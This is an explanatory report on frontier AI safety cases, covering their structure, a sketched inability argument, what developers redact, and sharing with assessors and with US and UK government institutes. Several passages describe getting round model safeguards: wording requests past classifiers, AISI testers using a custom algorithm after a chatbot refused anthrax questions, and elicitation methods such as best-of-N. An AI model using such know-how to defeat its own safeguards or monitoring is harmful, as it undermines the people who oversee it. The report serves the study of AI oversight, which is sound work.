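# Sharing safety cases for frontier AI with governments and outside assessors

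## What a safety case is and why part of it stays private

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write them to obtain a licence, and makers of aircraft and self-driving cars use them too. In recent years researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A full case for such a model describes how the developer built it, what it can do in dangerous fields and how its safeguards work. Some of this would help an attacker or a competitor, so governments and researchers ask developers to publish what they can and show the rest privately to governments and to assessors, the independent organisations that check a developer's safety claims.

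*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the use of safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to assure safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case regime, the company chooses its own methods and has to show that they were enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in much the same way but adds that the argument must be "defensible", which implies a reader who will raise objections.

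It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on the question, though most practitioners consider the method effective. They also cite critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and nearly as difficult to review.

### The four components

Every safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds: what the system is, who may use it and how, which later changes would require a new case, and how long the case remains valid. The objectives define "safe enough" as a requirement someone can check, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims,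 such as test results, expert judgements or records of internal procedures.

A safety case must argue that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Evidence that the developer ran the best available tests describes a process, not an outcome, so the developer must also explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe.

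### An example: a model behind an API

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose scope covers an imaginary model's size, training, access and monitoring. The model has a trillion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The developer trained it on web text using 10^26 arithmetic operations, then fine-tuned it on human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can reach it through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. An AI assistant monitors this traffic and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff.

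A safety margin is a validity condition, a stated circumstance that must continue to hold for the safety case's conclusion to stand. Models grow more capable after release as people find better prompts and build scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. The developer in the sketch therefore allows for one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and for the effect of additional training with more than 10 per cent of the original computing power. Once the model outgrows that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

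The sketch states its objective numerically, defining unacceptable risk as a probability of 10^-7 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No trial could measure a rate that low. If a thousand independent models were exactly at the threshold and each ran for a thousand years, the chance of even one such event would be about one in ten. The developer therefore has to reason from what it can observe to show that the objective is met.

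The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer identifies the ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe. The evidence is a risk identification report, with outside verification.
2. Experts help to set a red line for each dangerous capability, a level that the model must not reach. The evidence is a record of whom the developer consulted and what they concluded.
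3. The developer tests the model against the red lines, and outside red-teamers, who attack a system in order to find its failures, do the same. The evidence is their reports, together with the test script.
4. A forecast of later improvements supports the claim that the model will stay below the lines for as long as the case is valid.

A reviewer can accept the test results and still reject the conclusion, for example because a red line is too high or the list of dangers omits an important one. The step from "below every red line" to "less than 10^-7 a year" is the hardest to defend, since capability thresholds are only proxies for risk, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case with this structure would be sound, even for near-future systems.

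Inability arguments also stop working once a model crosses a red line. The developer then has to argue that control measures prevent the harm, that the model reliably refrains from it, or that other trustworthy AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024, none of these alternatives had well-established methods behind it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and the higher "Critical", and in August 2026 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company's models as reaching "Critical" in cybersecurity. The developer of a model at that level can no longer rely on an inability argument for cyberattacks, so the case has to depend on safeguards. The details of those safeguards are among the things a developer has most reason to keep from attackers.

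### Documents that resemble a safety case

Developers already write several other kinds of document about severe risks, and the names are easy to mix up.

| Document | What it covers | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system in a stated setting, with an argument that it is safe enough there | Reviewers and decision-makers |
| Safety framework | The company's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks in all its frontier models | The public |
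| System card | One model's capabilities, test results and limitations, usually at release | The public |
| Risk report | The developer's own assessment of the risks of its models | The public |
| Model Report | A model's systemic risks, under the EU Code of Practice | The European AI Office |

The *Preparedness Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are both safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote the latter to meet Californian and European rules, and it applies to the company's covered models as a class. A developer can use a framework in a safety case by arguing that its model stays below the framework's thresholds or that it has put the promised safeguards in place. The developer must also justify the framework itself and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. A compliance review does not cover this, because it checks only whether a company followed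 its own policy.

System cards are closer to safety cases in one respect, because each covers a particular model. Buhl and colleagues note that system cards arguably make inability arguments already, though readers have to reconstruct the steps. The risk report is the published document closest to a safety case. Under European rules, developers send the Model Report to a regulator and need not publish it in full.

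### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Normally, the developer produces a safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker uses it to make a decision, such as whether to release the system. One body may fill two of these roles. A nuclear regulator, for example, both reviews the case and grants or refuses the licence, and often comments on drafts long before the plant is built.

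In frontier AI, the developer usually makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so these roles may change. Once a model is in use, a developer that claimed a certain success rate for a safeguard should track the real rate, and revise the safety case when someone finds a new way around the safeguard.

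Three groups outside the company have an interest in reading the case. The public, which includes independent researchers and customers, bears the risk and sees only what the developer publishes. Assessors can examine private evidence and report on it, but they cannot stop a release unless a contract or law gives them that power. Governments include regulators, which can demand documents and enforce rules, and institutes that test frontier models but are not regulators, chiefly CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the developer Anthropic, proposes setting some of these roles in law, with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded assessors, whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its internal systems.

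Outside readers matter more for safety cases than for compliance with fixed rules. Anyone can check whether a company followed a clear public rule, but the verdict on a safety case depends on judgement. Buhl and colleagues warn that inadequate cases might sometimes pass, that reviewers might have more room for undue favours, and that regulators might come to rely on the industry for their knowledge of safety practices. These problems are harder to detect when part of the case is secret, because the public cannot tell whether the reviewer did the job well. As partial remedies, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits.

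### The Seoul commitment to share in private

A more complete safety case contains more information that the developer has reason to withhold. In the API example, a precise red line for biological weapons would have to specify which tasks a model must fail at, which comes close to listing the steps that matter for building one. The scope describes architecture and training, which competitors would like to know. A vaguer case would be safer to publish but would give a reviewer less to test.

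On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which deal with this conflict. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories.

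Commitment VII, preserved in AGORA's unofficial copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two sentences. In the first, companies promise public transparency about how they carry out commitments I to VI, which cover risk assessment, thresholds for intolerable risk, mitigations, the procedure when a model reaches a threshold, continued investment in these measures, and internal accountability. They may withhold information if publishing it would add to the risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the second, companies "should still share more detailed information", which the public does not get, with "trusted actors", including "their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

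The text defines only one of its terms for recipients, "home governments", as the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic that is the United States, so the British institute can receive their material only as an appointed body or as some other trusted actor. The text does not say who qualifies as trusted or who appoints the body. It sets no level of detail, format or date, so a company could brief its government before or after a release. It names nobody to weigh commercial harm against the benefit to society, so in practice the company that wants to keep the secret does the weighing. The wording also leaves unclear whether the test of proportion applies only to commercial information. If it does, any increase in risk, however slight, justifies withholding.

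The commitment to private sharing is also weaker, since the companies "will" provide public transparency but "should" share the rest, and only "as appropriate". Commitment VIII adds that they will explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The signatories promised safety frameworks, not safety cases, and a government that receives "more detailed information" under commitment VII may get test results without any argument connecting them to a conclusion.

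### How far developers now write safety cases

Companies included parts of the safety case method in their policies before they used the term. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to "develop an affirmative case" on misaligned models. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

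OpenAI adopted the term on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the company called "an aspirational north star". It conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

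OpenAI's training safety guidelines describe how a safety case passes from author to decision-maker inside the company. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the case writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies may read the case, and auditors must have enough access to verify it. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing all the affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

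These guidelines are narrower in scope than the API example. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. A safety case under them could support a decision to continue training a model, but the company would need a further argument before offering it to customers.

Following good practices also does not, by itself, demonstrate that a system is safe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the guidelines as a list of aspirations and thought that fully implementing them would put the field far ahead of where it was. But he doubted that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues' definition supports him, since it excludes checklists of best practice. OpenAI itself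 said only that the guidelines should form part of a safety case.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) said the company had already "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and now demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The post shows that a process exists, but an outsider would have to read one of the resulting documents to judge how close it comes to the standard that OpenAI had called an aspiration in September.

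Some outsiders may be able to assess part of a developer's safety argument. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that their first assessments would concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases". Complementing a safety case is a looser task than reviewing one, because an assessor can test particular claims about a model and publish the findings without judging whether the developer's whole argument holds.

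The company has since proposed that the same burden of proof should apply across the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. They proposed that the first threshold should depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does.

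## Which information goes to which reader

A developer must describe its safeguards to show that they are sufficient, but few parts of a safety case suit every reader. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose dividing the information by reader. Only governments would learn how a developer builds and deploys its models, including the architecture, computing power, training data and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about mitigations and about risks, such as test results and incidents. A developer would get its competitors' information only if it contributed its own. The public would still have the technical reports that developers already publish.

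Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from inside a company it would cover. It also deals with safety reporting in general, and a safety case is harder to divide among readers because someone who doesn't receive one item may be unable to follow the whole argument.

### Grounds for withholding

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows staff to redact a public risk report for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. These reasons cover very different material, and disclosure would harm different people in each case.

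A test of a model's biological skills may contain questions and answers about growing or spreading a pathogen. Publishing them could endanger the public, because an attacker could learn from them. It would also spoil the test, since later models could learn the answers from the web. Biologists among the assessors and in government need to see the questions to judge whether the test covers the difficult steps of building a weapon. Other readers don't need the questions if they know who wrote them and how hard experts found them.

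Kolt and colleagues would let experts and participating developers see whether a model can name the most hazardous and accessible agents, or explain how to obtain a pandemic pathogen. But they would share evaluations of general laboratory and design skills only with governments. Their categories seem to reflect commercial sensitivity more than physical danger.

Details of the safeguards help an attacker misuse the model itself. A developer may run classifiers, which are models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Someone who knew what a classifier missed could word requests to get past it. In October 2024 Anthropic published an outline of a planned system with access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards. The public can follow an argument at that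 level, but an assessor who has to decide whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker needs the design and the record of successful attacks.

Security arrangements protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could run without the developer's safeguards. The safety case in the API example assumes that users reach the model through the developer's servers, which would no longer be true if the weights were stolen. A reviewer therefore has reason to ask about security even when the case is about biological weapons. Kolt and colleagues would give only governments the list of known vulnerabilities in the developer's software and the locations of its data centres. They would tell experts and other developers, as well as governments, about encryption standards, access controls and staff screening.

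Trade secrets include the architecture, the training data and methods, and the amount of computing power. Disclosing them harms the developer first, but a careless competitor that copied the methods could then harm others. Governments can use this information to prepare for future models, and assessors need whatever the safety case's argument depends on. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate model capabilities from ways of reducing risk, because they count a new alignment technique as both. They list examples for cybersecurity and biosecurity but give no exact definition.

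Customer data enters a safety case through usage records. To show that the monitoring assistant in the API example catches misuse, the developer would probably have to examine real conversations, which may contain health details or a company's plans. An assessor measuring how often the assistant misses a violation can work from counts and samples without names, but a government investigating a suspected attacker needs the person's name.

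In many legal systems, a developer can keep its lawyers' confidential advice about an incident or a release out of court, but it may lose this privilege by showing the advice to an outsider. Reviewers rarely need the advice, but they do need the facts behind it, and a developer could make those facts hard to obtain by having its lawyers run every incident investigation. Under its policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers everything in a risk report except what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights, such as the right to treat information as confidential. The company expects to make few cuts to protect its legal rights, and it rules out redacting the reviewers' copy merely because a passage is sensitive or might leak.

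Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. They suggest safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability arising from what it reports.

A government may withhold classified test results from the developer's own staff. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study that risk outside a classified setting. The developer might then have to base its safety case on a conclusion it must take on trust, and an assessor would need a security clearance to check the evidence.

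Developers also worry that sharing information will damage their reputations. This is a poor reason to withhold it, because an embarrassing incident may be the evidence a reviewer most needs. Kolt and colleagues propose removing the developer's name from some of the reports that go to experts and competitors, and giving the named version to governments that can protect it. Removing the name from a safety case would rarely conceal the developer, because a safety case describes one identifiable system.

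### The example case, item by item

The table below applies these grounds to the API example. It adds an incident record and the views of staff who disagreed, which a real case would also need. The table is an analysis, not a rule that any developer or government follows. "Government" means a body that can protect and understand the material.

| Item | Public | Assessor | Government | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
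| System specification | Summary of the training, full account of who has access | Full, where the argument relies on it | Full | Competitors could use the training details. An assessor must know that the developer tested the model it is releasing. |
| Threshold and its justification | Numerical objective in full, biological and cyber red lines in summary | Full | Full | A limit of 10^-7 a year reveals nothing dangerous. A precise biological red line may list the steps towards a weapon. |
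| Test method | Summary, including the effort spent on drawing out the capability | Full, with hazardous questions in a secure setting | Full | Attackers could learn from the questions. Every reader needs to know how hard the testers tried. |
| Raw results | Summary of the scores, no transcripts from hazardous tests | Full | Full for the specialist agency, summary for others | The model's answers may themselves be instructions. An assessor needs them to check the scoring. |
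| Safeguard design | Summary of the layers and their measured failure rates | Full | Full for bodies that test safeguards, summary for others | Each extra copy of the design adds to the chance that an attacker obtains it. |
| Incident record | Summary of the cause, scale and response | Full, without customers' names | Full, with names where an investigation needs them | Incidents show whether safeguards work outside a test. |
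| Dissenting staff views | Summary, without names | Full, without names | Full, without names | Staff may stop writing frankly if colleagues or journalists can identify them. A reviewer needs to know where insiders find the argument weak. |

The government column broadly follows Kolt and colleagues, who would give governments all three of their categories of information. They also suggest that a developer might share information about dangerous capabilities only with certain agencies, such as the one responsible for biosecurity.

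The first row differs from their scheme for assessors, which would keep architecture and training details from independent experts. An assessor may need those details. In the API example, the safety margin depends partly on how much computing power was used in the original training, and nobody can check that validity condition without knowing the figure. Anthropic's policy is closer to the table, since reviewers see nearly all of a risk report and must keep confidential such details as the model's architecture, cost and size.

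Some items contain details that need separate treatment. Buhl and colleagues include the names of the experts who helped set the red lines in the evidence for their example. An assessor can use the names to look for conflicts of interest and gaps in expertise. Publishing the names might draw unwelcome attention to people who know how to build a weapon, and the public can judge the panel fairly well from its size and its members' fields.

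Little published guidance covers dissenting views. Kolt and colleagues come closest by asking developers to report circumstances in which internal review procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. They would send this information to governments, experts and other developers.

### How a redaction can break an argument

The inability argument in the API example rests mainly on the model scoring below the red line on a test of dangerous skills. The test shows that a determined user could get at least that score from the same model, but such a user might get a higher one. The developer therefore needs a further premise, that a determined user could not raise the score enough to reach the red line.

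The evidence for that premise is the record of elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out what a model can do. The record includes the number of attempts per question, the tools the model had, any extra training for the task, and the time skilled people spent on prompts. If the developer redacts this record, the public version still shows a score and a red line, but they no longer support the conclusion.

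The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a test result. If a model solves each task on 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it scores about 10 per cent with one attempt per task. A user who can make 20 attempts at a task and recognise a correct answer succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If the red line were 50 per cent, the same model would be well below it when tested with one attempt per task and far above it when tested with 20.

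In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason in steps. A reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to ask whether the testers had used these techniques. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

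OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, so its tests have to be conservative. The company makes an exception for machine learning research, where it does not expect other groups to try significantly harder than its own staff. There it may also judge a model by how much it has sped up the company's own research. Those figures are commercially sensitive, and an outsider who cannot see them lacks part of the evidence.

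Redacting the threshold has a similar effect, because a reader cannot tell whether a score of 30 per cent is reassuring without knowing what score would be alarming. Leaving out which version of the model the testers used also has this effect if the developer trained the model further before release. A statement that a safeguard blocked 99 per cent of attacks means little without the number of attacks and the skill of the attackers.

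Many redactions don't weaken the argument. For example, the developer can remove the text of every biological question if it still states how many there were, who wrote them, how well experts scored and how the testers elicited the answers. The amount of text removed is a poor guide to the harm, because one missing sentence about elicitation can matter more than a missing appendix of test questions. Since the developer carries the burden of proof, readers who cannot see a premise should treat it as unproven, even if they suspect that the hidden evidence is good.

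### Developers' published rules

Anthropic has published reasons for its redactions since its first risk report. In that pilot, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without a matching public benefit. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives almost the same two reasons. Both reports apply the public benefit test only to commercially sensitive information, while the Seoul commitment is unclear about whether the test also applies to text that increases risk. In a later report, under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic left out the word "directly", which would also permit it to remove text that raises the risk indirectly.

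All three reports state that Anthropic made the redacted passages available to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly. For the pilot, the assessor METR also received all of them. In the two later reports, Anthropic promises them to "some external reviewers". Anthropic asked the internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

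The *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned this practice into rules. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to disclosing the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report. The company aims to briefly justify each one, but warns that many justifications will be very general. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with as few as possible. Anthropic argues that so many informed employees could object if the public version concealed too much.

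The policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. Omitting a passage on elicitation would often meet this definition, but omitting the wording of a test question usually would not.

Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer for a significantly redacted report only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A significantly redacted report about a less capable model's biological skills could therefore appear without outside review. People in Anthropic's own governance also decide whether a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term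 Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. The trust can ask for an outside review in other cases. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, the research centre behind the paper by Buhl and colleagues, welcomed the risk reports for their transparency but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no rule on redaction. It is a public summary of a fuller framework that the company keeps under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI also records its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. The public therefore reads separate, shorter documents. Readers can see the gaps in a redacted report, but readers of a summary cannot tell whether the company left out a trade secret, a dangerous detail or a weak result.

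Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds above which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. An internal governance body reviews the case before the model's external release, and also before high-risk internal use if the danger concerns AI research. Version 3.1 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026 and still the newest listed on its website at the end of July, states that the company "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached such a level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information may include the model's characteristics, test design and results, and mitigation plans.

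This trigger depends on the developer's own judgement. A company that has used a safety case to convince itself that its mitigations are adequate will conclude that no unmitigated risk remains, and the aim to inform a government will no longer apply. The government would then not be told when the developer is confident but wrong, which is when it has most reason to check. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, likewise finds that the framework relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Some laws require developers to report regardless of what they conclude, and have their own redaction rules.

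### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mark each gap with its category and reason, although readers cannot judge the quality of the hidden evidence from a label. Readers who see "elicitation method, withheld for public safety" at least know that the test result lacks support. If a report has only a general notice at the front that the developer removed text for one of two reasons, readers cannot tell which reason applies to which gap. A label would be more useful if it also named the claim that the missing passage supports. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* would suit this approach because its chapter on sabotage is organised as numbered claims with the evidence under each.

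A summary can restore some of the missing premise. Instead of disclosing its prompts and tools, the developer could state how many hours specialists spent, how many answers they chose the best from (100, for example) and how much extra training raised the score. An attacker would learn little from this, and a reader could begin to judge how far the true capability might exceed the result. Kolt and colleagues suggest the same approach for incident reports, which would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

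Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an example of what a developer can publish safely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. These figures let a reader judge the scale of the failure without helping anyone make a weapon.

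A summary can mislead because the developer writes it. A company could report the hours its testers spent but omit that they used an outdated version of the model. Someone therefore has to compare the summary with the original. For the pilot report, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, gathered further private evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on Anthropic's choices. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. An assessor who sees the report before publication can therefore get a misleading passage changed, as well as criticize it afterwards.

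METR later examined redactions more systematically. With access to the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Under the current policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to describe the scope of the redactions and say whether they accept the stated reasons. Reviewers also judge whether the company has struck a reasonable balance with society's interest in transparency, and whether any redacted material bears on their disagreements with the report. The answer to this last question is the most useful to the public, because it shows whether a dispute depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see. METR also tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on private evidence, so readers know which of its judgements they cannot check.

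An assessor who compares the public and private versions can confirm that the public one does not misrepresent the private one. The assessor still cannot tell from this whether the private version is complete, since the developer may have left the same fact out of both. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of the February risk report, lists what METR had used for its earlier review. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, obtained a draft of an internal review, and asked the company more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.

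## Voluntary agreements with government institutes

The American and British governments get most of their early access to frontier models because developers choose to give it. The developers' main contact in Washington is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In London it is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal power to demand a model. Both institutes test models, often before release, and tell the developer what they find, but neither can stop a release.

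### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, each a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as legally non-binding. They gave the institute access to the companies' models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, since the two governments had agreed that April to develop tests together. By August, the British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

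On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

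The agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. They also help the government follow "the state of international AI competition", which gives CAISI a reason to examine a model even if it is not dangerous. Developers get expertise they lack. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security knowledge complements the company's own testing, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported.

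By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The agreements cover testing before and after release, but NIST did not break the total down by stage, developer or length of evaluation. The total shows that CAISI tests models regularly, but it is little evidence of how thorough the tests are.

### From the model to the published result

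Once an agreement is in place, the developer supplies a model. NIST states that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to answer questions about a pathogen will score badly on a biology test even if it could answer them. Without the refusals, testers can measure what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its safeguards.

Testing safeguards requires the version that customers will use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes four experts at AISI trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm.

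To interpret a result, the institute's testers would also need to know at least which version of the model they have, which safeguards are running and whether the developer intends to train the model further. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing but does not list any documents.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several government agencies who take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This partly solves the problem of classified nuclear knowledge that OpenAI raised, because officials with clearances can write the questions and judge the answers.

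After the tests, the institute sends its findings to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team for simulated attacks, said in the same New York Times article. The article, which News Times also carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reports that AISI's roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Gemini. The developer decides whether to repair a gap, and the institute can check the repair only if it receives the new version.

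Little of this is published as a verdict on a particular model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 and describes trends in their capabilities and safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* highlights the report's finding that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The public can learn from such a finding that biological risk deserves attention, but not whether a given developer's safeguards are adequate.

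CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published that November.

### Models to test or arguments to read

Public descriptions of these arrangements are almost entirely about models. NIST refers to evaluations and information-sharing, without mentioning safety cases or other written safety arguments. British ministers say AISI's agreements give it access to models before release. An institute may also receive documents, and the Seoul commitment to share "more detailed information" would cover them. But these descriptions don't show that either institute receives a complete safety case.

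An institute with access only to the model can check part of the case in the API example. It can repeat the tests of dangerous skills and try harder than the developer did to draw those skills out. If the model then scores above the red line, the inability argument fails. If it doesn't, the developer's claim is more credible, but the institute still cannot judge the rest of the argument, such as the choice of red line or the forecast of later improvements.

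Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, because a 1 per cent rate would produce 300 straight failures only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300). They cannot rule out a rate slightly below 1 per cent, and at 1 per cent an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this calculation understates their chance of success.

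A reviewer reading a written argument can look for dangers it omits and steps that don't follow, but has to trust the reported evidence.

| What the institute has | What it can conclude | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model with safeguards removed | A minimum for what the model can do | Whether the safeguards work, or whether more effort would raise the score |
| Model as customers will use it | Whether its testers could defeat the safeguards in the time they had | Whether someone else will defeat them later |
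| Written safety case | Whether the conclusion follows if the evidence is as described | Whether the evidence is as described |
| Model and safety case together | Whether the argument holds where tests can check it | Claims about future use, or about what the developer will do |

A government that has tested a model can therefore warn with some confidence that the model is dangerous, but it has much weaker grounds for declaring the model safe enough. A developer that advertises government testing as proof of safety claims more than the tests can support.

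### The 30-day arrangement

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a second route for the American government to get early access to models. The procedure it describes has several stages and concerns only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
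2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
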